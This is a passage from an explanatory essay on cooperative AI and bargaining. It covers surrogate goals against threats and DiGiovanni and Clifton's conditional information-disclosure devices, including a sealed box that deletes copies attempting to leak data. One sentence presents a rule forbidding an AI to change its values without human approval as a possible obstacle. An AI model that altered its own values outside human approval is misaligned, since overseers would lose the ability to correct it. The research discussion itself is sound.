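Timing may matter too, especially for *surrogate goals*. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed these in 2016 and Tobias Baumann named them in 2017. Suppose an AI system values its factories and adopts an additional goal of protecting a pile of coloured glass. It gives in to threats against the glass exactly as often as it would have to threats against the factories. If smashing the glass takes fewer resources than bombing the factories, a rival will threaten the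 glass instead, and if the threat fails and the rival carries it out, nothing important is destroyed. Developers could accidentally prevent a system from adopting such a goal, for example by forbidding it ever to change its values without human approval when a war might leave no humans to ask.

### Disclosing a secret on conditions

Rivals may also fight because one side can't safely reveal what it knows. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a country that offers to divide some territory with a neighbour without knowing whether the neighbour's army is weak or strong. The neighbour could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but the inspectors would also learn which of two places is its weak point.

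Suppose the first country would gain 10 units from a sneak attack on the weak point and lose 20 from attacking the wrong place. If it has to guess, with even odds of being right, it would lose 5 on average, so it doesn't attack. An inspection would reveal the weak point and make the gain of 10 certain. A strong neighbour may therefore refuse inspection, and if the first country thinks its neighbour is unlikely enough to have a strong army, it offers too little and they fight.

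DiGiovanni and Clifton propose that each side use a device that reveals information only to a suitable device on the other side, so a party that submits a different device learns nothing. The neighbour's device would admit inspectors only if the first country's device were bound to make the agreed offer and not to attack the weak point. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support any efficient outcome that gives each party at least as much as it could expect to get if the others punished it.

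The simplest form of this solution requires devices to recognise each other exactly, so it is as fragile as the program that cooperates only with its copies. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore adapt Oesterheld's simulation method. With a small probability, their program reveals information or cooperates unconditionally. An opponent can exploit this, but if the probability is 1%, the opponent can gain at most about 2% of the highest payoff in the game.

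The proof assumes that the parties start with the same probabilities for each other's secrets and can all see the same random signal. In practice, an agent that shows its code may also reveal its secrets along with its commitments. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of both agents in a sealed box, where they can inspect each other and report only what the devices allow. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents.

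No existing institution or AI system is transparent enough for this, or able to bind itself so firmly. An agent's commitments may also be encoded in the parameters of a neural network, where another developer's system can't interpret them. Two companies that never worked together could each build an agent willing to disclose everything on fair conditions, and neither agent could tell that the other was willing.
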